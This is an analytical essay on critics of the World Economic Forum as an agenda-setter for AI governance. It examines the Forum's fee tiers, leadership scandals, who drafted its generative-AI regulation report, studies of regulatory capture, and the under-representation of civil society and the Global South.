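# Criticism of Davos and the World Economic Forum as Agenda-Setters for AI Governance

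## What the World Economic Forum is, and who criticises its part in AI policy

The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a Swiss foundation that brings together company executives, politicians, heads of international organisations and academics to discuss world affairs. Its best-known event is an invitation-only meeting held each January in Davos, a ski town in the eastern Swiss Alps, and commonly called "Davos". Artificial intelligence (AI) has become increasingly central to the Forum's work over the past decade. The heads of leading AI companies speak at Davos to an audience that includes the ministers who will have to regulate them, and the Forum publishes its own guidance on how governments and firms should govern the technology. Critics from several political directions object, some to the guidance and others to the whole arrangement that produces it.

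### A foundation that cannot make law

Klaus Schwab, a German engineer who taught business at the University of Geneva, founded the World Economic Forum in 1971 as the European Management Forum. He invited 450 executives from Western European firms to Davos to learn American management methods. The programme widened after the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed and war broke out in the Middle East in 1973. Political leaders began to attend in large numbers in January 1974. The Forum took its present name in 1987.

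The Forum is a not-for-profit foundation under the Swiss civil code. Since 2015 the Swiss government has also recognised it as an "other international body", a status well below that of an intergovernmental organisation. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) lists more than 1,000 staff, six offices and 11 centres, and defines the Forum's mission as improving the state of the world "through public-private cooperation".

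The World Economic Forum has no power to make law. Governments sometimes reach agreements at Davos, as Greece and Turkey did in 1988 when they signed a declaration that helped them avoid war, but they do so on their own authority. Any influence the Forum has over AI policy must therefore come by other means, chiefly by agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems people discuss, and in what terms, before anyone makes a formal decision.

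A board of trustees runs the foundation and chooses its own chair. The World Economic Forum listed 28 trustees in September 2026, including the two co-chairs. Fifteen hold posts in companies, and a sixteenth, the former US vice-president Al Gore, chairs an investment firm. The others include the heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization, the president of Singapore, a Rwandan minister and the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. No trustee is listed as the head of a trade union or campaign group. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind is on the board, but two trustees, Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Julie Sweet of Accenture, run companies that sell AI products or services.

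### Who pays, and what the payment buys

The World Economic Forum's money comes mainly from about 1,000 large companies, typically with more than five billion dollars in annual turnover. They pay yearly fees as members or partners, plus registration fees for meetings. The Forum reported a record 973 partners in 2026, up 15% from the 845 it counted in June 2023, when 120 were Strategic Partners, the top tier.

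Fees rise steeply with the tier. Lake (2026), in *Inside Davos’ pricey power club*, estimated them at about $75,000 a year for the bottom tier and $758,000 for Strategic Partners, plus up to $35,000 for each delegate's badge. She based these figures on earlier Forum disclosures and academic studies. Fortune (2025) had given a higher range, $100,000 to $1 million. The bottom tier cost about $52,000 in 2011 and the top one about $527,000, so both have risen by some 44%, roughly in line with American consumer prices. Business Insider reported in an older account, drawing on the BBC, that political leaders and activists attended free while companies paid 27,000 Swiss francs for each delegate.

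The tiers matter to critics because a higher fee buys a different kind of meeting. In 2011, according to Taipei Times' *What's the price tag to be a Davos Man?* (2011), basic membership brought one invitation and, for the price of a ticket, entry to the general sessions. A company that wanted private sessions with others in its industry had to move up to a tier at $137,000. Lake described a similar system in 2026, in which those who pay more get places on panels, closed-door roundtables and small moderated discussions between government officials and executives. On its page for one class of paying partner, the World Economic Forum describes companies that "shape the agenda at the industry, regional and global level" and enjoy "privileged access" to its networks and experts. A company may get less than the page promises, but advertising such influence fits poorly with the Forum's description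 of itself as an impartial convener.

At Davos, a person's badge determines which events they can enter. The white badge of a full delegate opens the Congress Centre, where the official sessions take place. Lesser passes admit their holders to some outlying venues. The Irish Times (2024) reported that, for the 2025 meeting, the Forum raised the price of one such pass, for the entourages of corporate leaders, from 100 to 1,000 francs. Hotel badges rank below these. The Forum does not issue them, and they only get people through the police perimeter to events in secured hotels. McDonnell (2026), in *Davos’ badge kerfuffle*, called this system of badges a "caste system". He found nearly 200 people waiting in the cold for hotel badges they had paid for, and a street market in fake or unofficial ones at more than 1,000 francs.

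Much of Davos also happens outside the Forum's programme, which complicates the complaint. Lake reports that in January 2026 Microsoft and McKinsey were among the companies that spent up to $1 million each to sponsor a venue for US government officials. The US State Department had approved the venue, and corporate sponsors paid for it. Critics who want to know who bought time with American officials that week will find only part of the answer in the Forum's fee schedule.

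### How the Forum came to AI

Technology became a main theme in January 2016, when the Forum titled its annual meeting "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution", Schwab's phrase for the present wave of digital and biological technologies. That October it announced a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco to work on policy for these technologies. National and regional offices followed, and the network now has about 19 centres on five continents. In June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, the Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance, since renamed the AI Global Alliance, which is now its main AI programme. The theme of the 2025 annual meeting was "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age". By 2026 the Forum also had a Centre for AI Excellence, and its co-chairs named AI governance among the defining issues of the year.

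All of these programmes use multistakeholder governance, as does nearly everything the Forum runs. In this model, companies, governments, experts and civil society make rules or policy together. (Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as unions, rights groups and campaigns.) The older alternative is multilateral governance, in which the members are states, as in the United Nations. Each delegate speaks for a government, and membership follows from being a state. A multistakeholder body has no such rule, so someone has to decide who counts as a stakeholder and how many seats each group gets. The Forum usually makes those decisions for its own bodies. The two models overlap in practice. In 2019 the Forum and the United Nations signed a partnership to speed up work on the UN's development goals.

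The World Economic Forum says it prefers the multistakeholder model because current problems are too complex, and change too fast, for any one country, sector or organisation to solve alone. In its annual report, it cites interacting technological change, geopolitical shocks, economic transformation and environmental pressures, and concludes that the people affected must first reach a shared understanding. AI fits this argument fairly well. A handful of companies hold most of the technical knowledge and computing power, treaties take years to negotiate, and a ministry that never talks to the companies will probably write poor rules. Critics can accept all of this and still object, because a government can consult a company without letting it help make the rules.

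### Turnover at the top

Critics who ask who could correct the Forum if it went wrong now cite its leadership troubles. According to Blaze Media's *Klaus Schwab abruptly quits as WEF chair*, Schwab told trustees and staff on 1 April 2025 that he would step down, and the Forum expected him to complete his departure by January 2027. But on 21 April the World Economic Forum (2025) announced that he had resigned with immediate effect and that Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, a former head of Nestlé, would be interim chair of the board.

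The hurry was due to anonymous whistleblowers, who accused Schwab of misusing the Forum's resources. Fortune (2025) reported allegations about travel expenses, his wife Hilde's private use of a Forum property, and gifts that included fur coats, Tiffany cufflinks and Russian tea sets. Schwab denied wrongdoing and promised to repay any expense found to be personal. The board hired outside lawyers, and on 15 August 2025 the World Economic Forum (2025) announced that there was "no evidence of material wrongdoing" by Schwab, that there had been minor irregularities, and that the organisation needed to become more institutional. Brabeck-Letmathe left the same day. Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chairman of the drug company Roche, took over as interim co-chairs, according to Bloomberg's *World Economic Forum Clears Schwab, Names Fink as Co-Chair*.

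Six months later, on 26 February 2026, Børge Brende, a Norwegian who had been president since 2017, resigned. A few weeks earlier, the Forum had opened an investigation into his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Brende has said that he knew nothing of Epstein's criminal past, according to Arab News' *CEO of World Economic Forum quits after Epstein ties scrutinized* (2026). In its statement announcing his exit, the World Economic Forum (2026) said that outside counsel had found no concerns beyond those already disclosed. Alois Zwinggi, a member of the managing board, became interim president and chief executive, and by September his title no longer included "interim".

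On 4 December 2026 the Forum announced that its trustees had voted unanimously to offer the post of chair to Christine Lagarde, the outgoing president of the European Central Bank and already a trustee. She would start in the second half of March 2027, as Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026) reported, and Fink and Hoffmann remain co-chairs until then. The bank's ethics committee and governing council still have to approve the move, according to Prokerala's *World Economic Forum board names Christine Lagarde as new chief*.

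These episodes have a limited bearing on the Forum's accountability. In both cases the Forum itself commissioned the inquiry and announced the result, and no electorate or assembly of states had a say in who left or who came next. The episodes did not concern AI, and expense claims and a president's private acquaintances do not show who drafts a report on AI regulation. An older case is closer to the worry about corporate influence. In 2004 the chief executive, José María Figueres, resigned over more than $900,000 in undeclared consultancy fees from the French telecommunications firm Alcatel.

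### The critics, and the conspiracy theories

The Forum's critics often have little else in common. Campaign groups and the political left object to corporate power. Tax Justice UK's *Davos* (2026), a typical example, complains that decisions made in "closed-door meetings" will shape everyone's lives while the public is not invited, and calls for fair taxation and more accountability. This overstates the Forum's formal role, since its sessions produce no binding decisions, but the complaint about access is easier to defend given the Forum's prices.

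Academic critics tend to make a narrower claim, which concerns unaccountable influence more than wealth itself. They argue that the Forum helps to decide what counts as a problem and which solutions seem reasonable, although it has no public mandate and voters cannot remove it. This influence is harder to prove than a fee or a guest list, because a researcher has to trace an idea from a Forum meeting into a law or standard and show that it would not have got there anyway.

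Critics on the nationalist right object that the Forum erodes national sovereignty. Blaze Media, an American conservative outlet, called it a "technocratic globalist organization" in its report on Schwab's exit. These critics often quote Schwab's 2017 boast that graduates of the Forum's Young Global Leaders programme had "penetrated" national cabinets and made up more than half of Canada's. The boast proves less than they think, because the programme selects people who are already rising, and a politician who once joined it need not take instructions from it. Nationalist leaders also take part in Davos. Jair Bolsonaro gave a keynote address there in 2019, and Donald Trump was on the programme in 2026.

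The "Great Reset" conspiracy theories are distinct from other criticism of the Forum. In June 2020 the Forum launched the Great Reset initiative, a loose set of proposals for making economies greener and more equal as they recovered from the Covid-19 pandemic, and Schwab co-wrote an accompanying book. Conspiracy theorists took this as an admission that a global elite had staged the pandemic, or exploited it, to abolish private property and install a world government. Some versions repeat old antisemitic myths. The theorists took a slogan from a 2016 Forum video, which predicted that people would own nothing and be happy. That line came from a Danish politician's essay imagining life in a future city. Fact-checkers have found no evidence of the plot, and the Forum is a foundation with no power to make laws.

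These theories make it harder for serious critics to be heard, because they need some of the same words. "Unelected", "behind closed doors" and "agenda" are fair descriptions of things anyone can check against a list of trustees or a membership page, but a reader who has met these words in a video about microchips may stop reading there. The Forum's defenders can then answer only the weakest opponents. How much this has harmed the critics is hard to measure. The theories also draw attention to secret orders, when the more plausible kind of influence doesn't require them and works through invitations, funding and the choice of topics, much of it in public.

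Serious critics of the Forum's role in AI policy make three charges. The broadest is that it lets industry shape the rules. At worst, this would amount to regulatory capture, in which regulation shifts from serving the public interest towards serving the regulated industry. Testing this charge requires fieldwork, documents and interviews that show how the Forum's guidance is produced and where it goes. The second charge is that the Forum leaves out civil society and the Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Participation figures and public protests are relevant here. The third is that lab leaders, the heads of companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, serve their companies' interests when they come to Davos and warn about the technology they are building. Judging this requires comparing what the lab leaders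 said with what their companies did.

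## Does the Forum let industry write the rules? Evidence from fieldwork, documents and interviews

Few researchers have watched the Forum at work. The closest account is *Discreet Power*, by the social anthropologist Christina Garsten and the sociologist Adrienne Sörbom, who followed the Forum on and off for four years and went to Davos each January from 2011 to 2013. They recount that they first arrived without an invitation or a badge. They had arranged to meet a Scandinavian foundation executive at a pizzeria inside the security fence. A guard let them through after some pleading but kept them in sight until they reached the door. Later they walked along the fence for an hour, trying to get in at every gate.

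Over the following years they attended Forum events when they could get permission and otherwise stayed at the edges, talking to participants, drivers, bartenders, journalists and Occupy protesters. They also interviewed company funders and Forum staff, and spoke to Klaus Schwab. This fieldwork is good evidence of how people get in and what they think they gain, but much weaker evidence of what ministers and executives say to each other in closed rooms.

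### Influence without a mandate

One of the two researchers' first interviews was with the president of a CEO-led association of some 200 companies. He told them that the Forum made no decisions and did no advocacy in its own name. He called it "an idea distributor" that gave its strategic partners a venue to pursue issues and make decisions themselves. He also described his own association as "the leading voice of the global capital". After he left, the waiters kept looking after the researchers, and for several days the café held the table for them at lunchtime without being asked. They had gained some of his prestige, and they felt for the first time how attractive it was to belong.

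Garsten and Sörbom call what they saw "discretionary governance", meaning discreet influence that the Forum exercises at its own discretion, outside the usual democratic controls. The article *Discretionary Governance* breaks the concept into selection, secrecy and status. The Forum selects the members of its expert councils and other communities by its own criteria. In a sample of people at Forum meetings between 2011 and 2013, 41% came from business, 16% were senior public officials and 16% came from non-governmental organisations. Many discussions are secret only in that participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Together, selection and secrecy raise participants' status, which they can then use elsewhere. Participants attend as individuals, so a minister at a private session doesn't formally speak for a government, and a parliament would find it hard to hold her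 to what she said.

The same research shows how weak the Forum's position is. Its authority lasts only as long as other people recognise it, so it has to keep attracting powerful guests and persuading them that its topics matter. Garsten and Sörbom argue in their 2016 article *Magical formulae for market futures* that the Davos meeting gives participants a strong sense that they can change the world, although nobody makes political decisions there. They also suggest that attacks on the Forum as a secret society add to its allure. A government that stopped finding the Forum useful could ignore it, which it could not do with a regulator or a treaty body.

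They also write that officials at the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund accept and authorise ideas worked out at the Forum. That would be the most important finding for anyone worried about AI rules, but the article asserts it in general terms and does not trace a particular idea from one institution to the next. The Davos visits also took place before AI became a main topic at the Forum, so the research explains how the Forum could influence AI policy but does not establish whether it has.

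### A future that leaves little to discuss

Kasper Schiølin's *Revolutionary Dreams* (2020) examines how the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" passed from the Forum into Danish politics. He uses the term "future essentialism" for talk that presents one future as fixed and already on its way, with prosperity for countries that prepare and decline for those that don't. People who accept this are left to discuss only how to adapt. A minister who believes that AI will transform the economy whatever she does will ask how her country can adopt it faster. She is less likely to ask whether some uses should be banned or who should own the systems, even if nobody has argued against asking.

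Moll (2022), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, goes further and calls the phrase an ideology that serves economic and political elites. He describes a standard argument in which the speaker lists between seven and fifteen impressive technologies, declares that they are converging as never before, predicts that they will disrupt every part of life, and cites the three earlier industrial revolutions as precedents, with a machine or two for each. Moll shows that Schwab followed this pattern in 2016 and that other writers repeated it closely. He argues that a real industrial revolution transforms work, class and politics as well as machinery, and that recent digital technology only continues the third one. In his view, the exciting story of a fourth revolution hides the decline of the existing economic order.

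Moll published this nine months before ChatGPT's release, and his claim that AI marked no technological break looks much weaker today. His argument about ideology can still hold, because an accurate forecast can also serve the people who promote it. But if AI is transforming economies, a politician who says so may be describing what she sees, so her use of the phrase is poor evidence that the Forum has influenced her.

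Texts can show how a phrase spreads and which questions it displaces, but not whether a government would have acted differently without it, since ministers also use fashionable words to promote policies they chose for other reasons. Moll quotes the researcher Alison Gillwald, who in 2019 called the Fourth Industrial Revolution "one of the most successful lobbying and policy influence instruments of our time". To establish this claim, someone would have to identify the policies that the idea changed.

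### Who wrote the Forum's advice on regulating AI

The AI Global Alliance began in 2023 as the AI Governance Alliance, with the stated aim of responsibly designing and releasing transparent and inclusive AI systems. The Forum was still using that name in October 2024 and apparently dropped it in early 2025. On the World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance* page, adoption now comes first. The Alliance promotes "responsible and impactful AI adoption", and its goals are, in the order listed, to transform industries, make countries more competitive, improve governance and unlock innovation.

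Its programme has the same emphasis. Of seven workstreams, one brings policymakers and regulators together on governance, and another convenes chief scientists and AI producers to develop technical guardrails for advanced systems. The other five cover the use of AI in industry, regional competitiveness, companies built around AI, energy, and a scheme that honours businesses for successful AI projects. The World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* page lists seven reports for the first half of 2026, and six of them, judging by their titles, are about adoption, business transformation or national competitiveness. This shift suits companies that sell AI, but that doesn't mean they asked for it. Many governments became keener on adoption in the same years, and the Forum may have followed them.

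The Alliance's most direct advice to governments on regulation is the World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI*, published in October 2024. The Forum produced it with Accenture, a consultancy whose chief executive is a Forum trustee. It lists eleven people as lead authors or members of the project team. Two worked for the Forum and nine for Accenture, including the company's chief corporate and government affairs officer and a senior manager for government relations.

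A much larger working group commented on the drafts. The report acknowledges 106 of the group's members by name, and the table sorts them by the employer listed beside each name. The business category includes a trade association and a law firm. The table excludes Forum staff and the people thanked separately for their insights.

| Employer | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 48 | 45% |
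| Universities and research institutes | 21 | 20% |
| Governments and EU institutions | 17 | 16% |
| Civil society groups and think tanks | 15 | 14% |
| International organisations | 3 | 3% |
| Centres in the Forum's own network | 2 | 2% |

A few classifications are arguable, but changing them would shift the totals by only one or two. Business was the largest category but not a majority. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division each had a member, while OpenAI and Anthropic had none. The group also included people who often criticise the industry, among them Gary Marcus and staff of the Center for Humane Technology and the Center for AI Safety. No trade union is listed. The balance is therefore better than critics suggest among the people who commented, but much worse among those who drafted the text. The published list doesn't show who asked for which change, or whose requests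 the drafting team accepted.

The advice is mixed. The World Economic Forum mainly recommends that governments consider existing laws and regulators before creating new ones. They should also offer companies tax incentives, grants and access to public datasets in return for responsible practice, and clarify whether developers may train models on copyrighted work. AI companies would welcome much of this, but the Forum also tells governments to pay civil society groups for independent assessments, require that developers can trace a model's outputs to their origins, and consider treaties prohibiting some forms of AI. It acknowledges that the public may worry about regulatory capture, and recommends term limits on advisory boards and disclosure of industry's part in joint research.

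Even the report's preference for existing regulators doesn't simply reflect the industry's position. The report also sets out the case for a central AI agency, citing an article by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. It notes that opponents of such an agency think companies could capture it more easily. The recommendations alone give little indication of which sector drafted them.

### What would count as capture

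*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers through a particular mechanism. Capture is hard to prove under this definition, since neither a bad law nor heavy lobbying is enough on its own.

They list 15 such mechanisms. In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 experts from government, research and civil society, but did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, more than any other mechanism. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and the selective release of information in nine. Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that keep out smaller competitors,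 but most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, use "capture" more broadly. They describe 27 mechanisms in five groups, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events and governments adopting industry's framing. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and found 249 instances. The most common justification, present in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Before comparing notes, the two readers had chosen the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, so the totals depend heavily on the discussions that settled their differences. Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but accept that their data can't show whether any mechanism changed a regulatory outcome. By the stricter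 definition, many of the 249 instances are only attempts at capture or opportunities for it.

Neither study is about the Forum. Wei and colleagues examine policy in the United States and mention Davos when citing a "Davos Party" held by the news outlet Politico as an example of the media events that companies co-host. Birhane and colleagues mention neither Davos nor the Forum. But the private meetings with officials that the studies describe resemble the Forum's closed sessions for higher-paying partners, and the sponsored events resemble the venues that companies pay for along Davos's main street. The experts in seven of the American interviews worried that politicians defer to technology executives because of their status, which is close to what Garsten and Sörbom had seen in Davos more than a decade earlier. Standard-setting by industry consortia fits less well, because Birhane and colleagues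 mean bodies that shut out other interested groups, and the Forum's working group included such groups.

### Where the guidance reached a government

The clearest case of Forum guidance entering public policy comes from the UK. In June 2020 the government published guidelines for public bodies that buy AI systems. Its Office for AI had developed the guidelines with the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

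Nobody has shown that these guidelines served companies at the public's expense. They tell officials to assess the risks before they buy, to avoid systems whose workings they can't inspect, and to avoid depending on a single supplier. A company trying to bend the rules in its favour would probably not have asked for those provisions. A critic could reply that guidance on buying AI assumes governments should buy it, which suits every seller. That is a fair example of agenda-setting, though a mild one, since the British government wanted to use AI anyway.

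The Forum also has a platform on regulation with the United Arab Emirates. Such a partnership proves access, but not that it led to any law or rule. Governments may also influence the Forum. In its 2024 report, the World Economic Forum presents the Dubai Future Foundation as a model of how governments can plan ahead, and thanks the foundation's deputy chief executive for his insights. It also praises Singapore's guidance on data and AI, and an official from the Singaporean authority responsible sat in the working group. Governments, like companies, can use the Forum to promote their own approach, which a study of corporate influence alone would miss.

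On this evidence, the Forum has influence over AI policy, and industry plays a large part in producing what the Forum publishes. Capture is unproven, but the evidence doesn't rule it out, because agenda-setting leaves few traces.

### Two replies

The Forum's guidance is voluntary, which limits the harm it can do but does not remove it. Defenders of the Forum can point to this, and to the need for companies' technical knowledge in writing sensible rules for AI. Wei and colleagues accept much of this defence, calling industry participation essential to policymaking and saying that self-regulation can often be beneficial. But they also found experts who worried that voluntary commitments set the terms for later regulation, because a busy ministry tends to start from whatever framework already exists.

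The appeal to technical knowledge is weaker than it sounds, at least for the 2024 report. Of the 48 business members of the working group, about 20 had job titles in public policy, government relations or corporate affairs, and another eight or so were lawyers. Only a handful had titles that suggest technical work. The policy staff and lawyers know a great deal about how regulation affects their companies, and regulators should hear it, but that is different from knowing how the models behave.

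Thierry Malleret, a former Forum insider who wrote the Great Reset book with Schwab, offers a less flattering defence. He argues that Davos has turned into a trade fair and no longer sets a credible agenda. If he is right, critics are attacking an influence that has largely gone. His argument has some merit, since much of the week now takes place in venues that companies hire to meet customers. Yet Garsten and Sörbom were already calling Davos "a big marketplace" in 2016, and they still thought it shaped political agendas. Ministers and executives can do business and shape agendas in the same week. Malleret's argument also concerns the January meeting, whereas the Alliance runs all year and its working group spent months preparing its advice to regulators through interviews, workshops and comments on drafts. If Davos lost prestige, that advice would be easier to ignore, but the same people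 would still write it.

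## Who is in the room? Evidence on civil society and the Global South

Most people at Davos work for companies. In 2014 The Economist sorted the participants by background and also found that the great majority were men over 50. The nearest recent equivalent is a set of forecasts in the World Economic Forum's *A Spirit of Dialogue Brings Record Numbers of World Leaders to Davos* (2026), which the Forum issued six days before the meeting opened. The 2026 shares below assume 3,000 participants.

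| Group | 2014 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1,595 | 61% | about 1,700 | 57% |
| Government | 364 | 14% | 400 | 13% |
| Non-governmental organisations and other civil society | 246 | 9% | close to 200 | under 7% |
| Press | 234 | 9% | not given | – |
| Academia | 183 | 7% | unclear | – |

The share from business has hardly changed in twelve years. It would be about 60% in 2026 if the heads of almost 100 start-ups, whom the Forum mentions separately, are not already counted in the 1,700. Civil society's share seems to have shrunk. The "close to 200" includes unions, charities and faith groups, but the wording leaves unclear whether it also includes the heads of universities and think tanks. If it does, civil society and academia together fell from 16% to under 7%; otherwise, civil society alone fell from 9% to under 7%.

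The Forum has sometimes described these proportions generously. Its *Davos 2016 in numbers* (2016) called non-business participants "the largest group", but put them at about 900 out of 2,500. The Forum's annual report lists 830 chief executives, 12 Nobel laureates and about 80 start-ups at the 2026 meeting, but gives no figure for civil society.

Attendance is also lopsided by country. In 2020, 674 of some 3,000 participants came from the United States, 270 from the United Kingdom, 159 from Switzerland, 137 from Germany and 133 from India. Together, these five countries accounted for 46% of participants. India, the only one of the five in the Global South, had about 4% of the participants and more than a sixth of the world's people.

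Nobody appears to have published a count of who speaks at the AI sessions. A rough substitute is the Forum's list of 16 leading technology figures at the 2026 meeting. Thirteen worked for companies or investment funds and three for universities or research centres. Nine had American employers, and the rest worked in Britain, Canada, France or the United Arab Emirates. None worked in Africa, Latin America, India or China. The Forum's list of 31 political leaders includes about a dozen from the Global South, among them the presidents of Indonesia, Colombia and Mozambique. Both lists are publicity and favour famous names, but they suggest that the South is far better represented among the politicians at Davos than among the technology figures.

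The Forum also named 11 heads of civil society organisations, including Oxfam and the International Trade Union Confederation. So unions and critics of inequality do attend, but none of the 11 runs a group that works mainly on AI or digital rights.

### Who chooses the topics

A head count can't show who decides what the meeting is about. Kiva Allgood, who leads the Forum's work on manufacturing, said in a podcast released after the January meeting that small discussions between companies, governments and academics "set our agenda for the whole year" (World Economic Forum, 2026).

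Her example was a 2025 Davos discussion whose main finding was that too few people wanted to work in manufacturing and supply chains. Over the next year, more than 60 participants from industry, education and government helped write a training curriculum, which the Forum announced at Davos in 2026. The project looks harmless and has little to do with AI, but "too few people want these jobs" is how an employer would describe the problem. A union might have described the same facts as low pay, and the Forum might then have spent the year on something else.

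In the same podcast Mirek Dušek, who oversees the annual meeting, described frank discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities across nearly all mental tasks. The people he mentioned were technologists, economists and policymakers. Cathy Li, who heads the Forum's AI centre, spoke about helping countries control the AI they depend on. One proposal is the "digital embassy", in which a country stores its data in another country's data centre but keeps it under its own law. This could help governments that can't afford a data centre. The proposal is based on the view that access to AI is the main problem. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, took the same view at Davos when he advised developing countries to build AI infrastructure. He may be right, but his company has a commercial interest because it sells chips for that infrastructure.

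Civil society has a place in some of the Forum's technology work. Li's favourite moment of the week was a workshop on digital safety with faith leaders, campaigners against hate speech and groups that protect children online. But companies have more routes to governments. The Forum says 40% of business participants in 2026 joined one of eight discussions about particular countries' economic strategies, and it reports no similar figure for anyone else.

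### Three organised protests

The most successful protest against a Forum venture in technology policy concerned internet governance. In April 2014, after Edward Snowden had exposed mass surveillance by the US government, 1,480 people from 97 countries met in São Paulo and agreed on non-binding principles for governing the internet. That November the Forum, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, launched the NETmundial Initiative to put the principles into practice. The three organisations planned a 25-member council and gave themselves permanent seats on it.

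Critics compared the plan, with its permanent seats, to the UN Security Council. The Internet Society and the Internet Architecture Board, two of the main technical organisations, rejected it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had already called the initiative closed, top-down and opaque. The organisers dropped the permanent seats and promised to be more transparent, but they refused to admit observers to the council's first working meeting, at Stanford in March 2015. ICANN and the Forum, which had contributed $200,000 each, later withdrew, and the initiative ended in July 2016.

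The dispute was about who had authorised the organisers. It was more than a revolt against corporate power, since NetChoice, an American business lobby, also objected. The objectors won because the initiative could hardly claim to speak for the internet community without the organisations that maintain the internet's technical standards. Rights groups have no such leverage over AI, because large companies hold most of the technical capacity. A campaign group that leaves an AI programme deprives it of little except the group's approval.

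In the second protest, campaigners asked the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, in a letter to end the partnership that the Forum and the United Nations had signed in June 2019. ESCR-Net's *Corporate Capture of Global Governance* lists 289 organisations and 27 individuals as signatories, while Third World Economics' *End the United Nations-World Economic Forum partnership agreement* gives "over 250" groups. TNI, a research and campaign institute in Amsterdam, counts more than 400, probably because it kept collecting signatures.

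The letter's signatories expected company leaders to become "whisper advisors" to the heads of UN departments. They quoted a 2010 Forum report that described a global system where agreements between governments would be "not the sole and sometimes not the most crucial, component". The quotation is good evidence of what the Forum once hoped for. The letter gives no example of a UN decision that the partnership had changed, which is unsurprising because it was written three months after the signing. It lists agribusiness, oil and gas, pharmaceuticals, mining and arms as harmful industries, but mentions neither AI nor technology companies.

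The third protest, a 2021 letter signed by more than 170 groups, came much closer to AI. It opposed a UN plan for a high-level multistakeholder body on digital governance. In TNI's *The corporate capture of global governance*, the organisers predicted "a Big Tech led body for Global Governance of Big Tech". Their target was the UN, but they planned to press their demands before a Forum meeting in Singapore, which the Forum later cancelled because of the pandemic.

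### Rights-holders and stakeholders

Both letters depend on a distinction between people who hold rights and organisations that merely have an interest. A woman wrongly refused a benefit by an automated system has a right to fair treatment, which her government has a duty to protect. The company that sold the system has a commercial interest. If a committee seats both as stakeholders, her right becomes one preference among several, which the members may trade against the company's costs. The campaigners conclude that companies should not sit as equals with states, which at least owe duties to their citizens.

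This is a strong argument against giving companies a vote on binding rules. It has less force against a forum where people only talk and nobody votes. The signatories of the 2019 letter also oversimplify their opponents when they write of stakeholders "who only have profit at stake", since some of the people the Forum calls stakeholders are scientists and trade unionists. And somebody still has to speak for the rights-holders. Many governments do this badly, and nobody elected the campaign groups either. But the campaigners have shown that the label "stakeholder" hides a difference in standing, which the Forum rarely discusses when it counts participants.

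More recent critics have focused on legitimacy. Inderjeet Parmar, a professor of international politics in London, wrote in The Wire (2026) that the Forum faces "a profound legitimacy crisis". He based this partly on the Forum's own survey of more than 1,300 experts, which describes a growing sense that elites exclude ordinary people from decisions. Parmar concedes that Davos can be a rare place for rivals to meet. His article mentions AI only as one reason people fear for their jobs.

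Jenny Ricks (2026), general secretary of the Fight Inequality Alliance, attacked the Forum's claim that half of the leaders attending in 2026 would come from the Global South. "Representation without power is not inclusion," she wrote. Most of her article is about wealth, tax and war. The closest it comes to AI is a passage on Mexico, where she reports an activist's complaint about water privatisation and adds that developers in the state of Querétaro are seizing land for data centres to serve Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. The people affected by such a project are unlikely to be among the participants at Davos, even if more leaders from the Global South attend.

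Chandran Nair, the founder of a think tank in Asia, made the same point about presence and power in Pearls and Irritations' *Davos and the myth of a global conversation*. He noted that the Indonesian president's speech on free meals and corruption got little coverage compared with Donald Trump's. He also claims, wrongly, that the Forum has no African trustee. Its board includes a Rwandan minister and the Nigerian head of the World Trade Organization. His article, like Parmar's, is about Davos in general.

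### Rwanda, and the countries with no seat anywhere

Poorer countries' exclusion from AI governance goes well beyond the Forum. In September 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent international AI initiatives, including those of the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. Because governments negotiated these initiatives among themselves, critics can't use the figures to show that the Forum is worse than the alternatives. Davos, with participants from 130 countries, does better on attendance alone.

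Rwanda is a hard case for the critics. One of the Forum's technology centres is in Kigali, and it helped the government prepare the national AI policy that the cabinet approved in 2023. In April 2025 the centre, the technology ministry and the Forum organised a summit in Kigali on AI in Africa. Participating governments backed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. Paula Ingabire, the minister responsible for technology, sits on the Forum's board. Rwanda, a country of about 14 million people, has been an active participant, using the Forum to gain a part in AI policy that its size would not normally give it.

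But Rwanda's government and its civil society are different things. Paul Kagame won the 2024 presidential election with 99% of the vote, and independent journalists and opposition politicians work under severe restrictions. A partnership that strengthens the technology ministry does not by itself help a Rwandan who objects to how the ministry uses AI. The case therefore weakens the charge that the Forum shuts out the Global South, but not the charge about civil society. Rwanda is also unusual because few governments in the South have both a Forum centre and a trustee.

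### The case for mixed company

The World Economic Forum says in its latest annual report that multistakeholder engagement "remains central to who we are", and there is a good case for it. AI companies hold most of the technical knowledge and operate in more countries than any regulator covers, so states would struggle to enforce rules without them. A minister from a small country can meet more executives, researchers and fellow ministers in a week at Davos than in months of travel.

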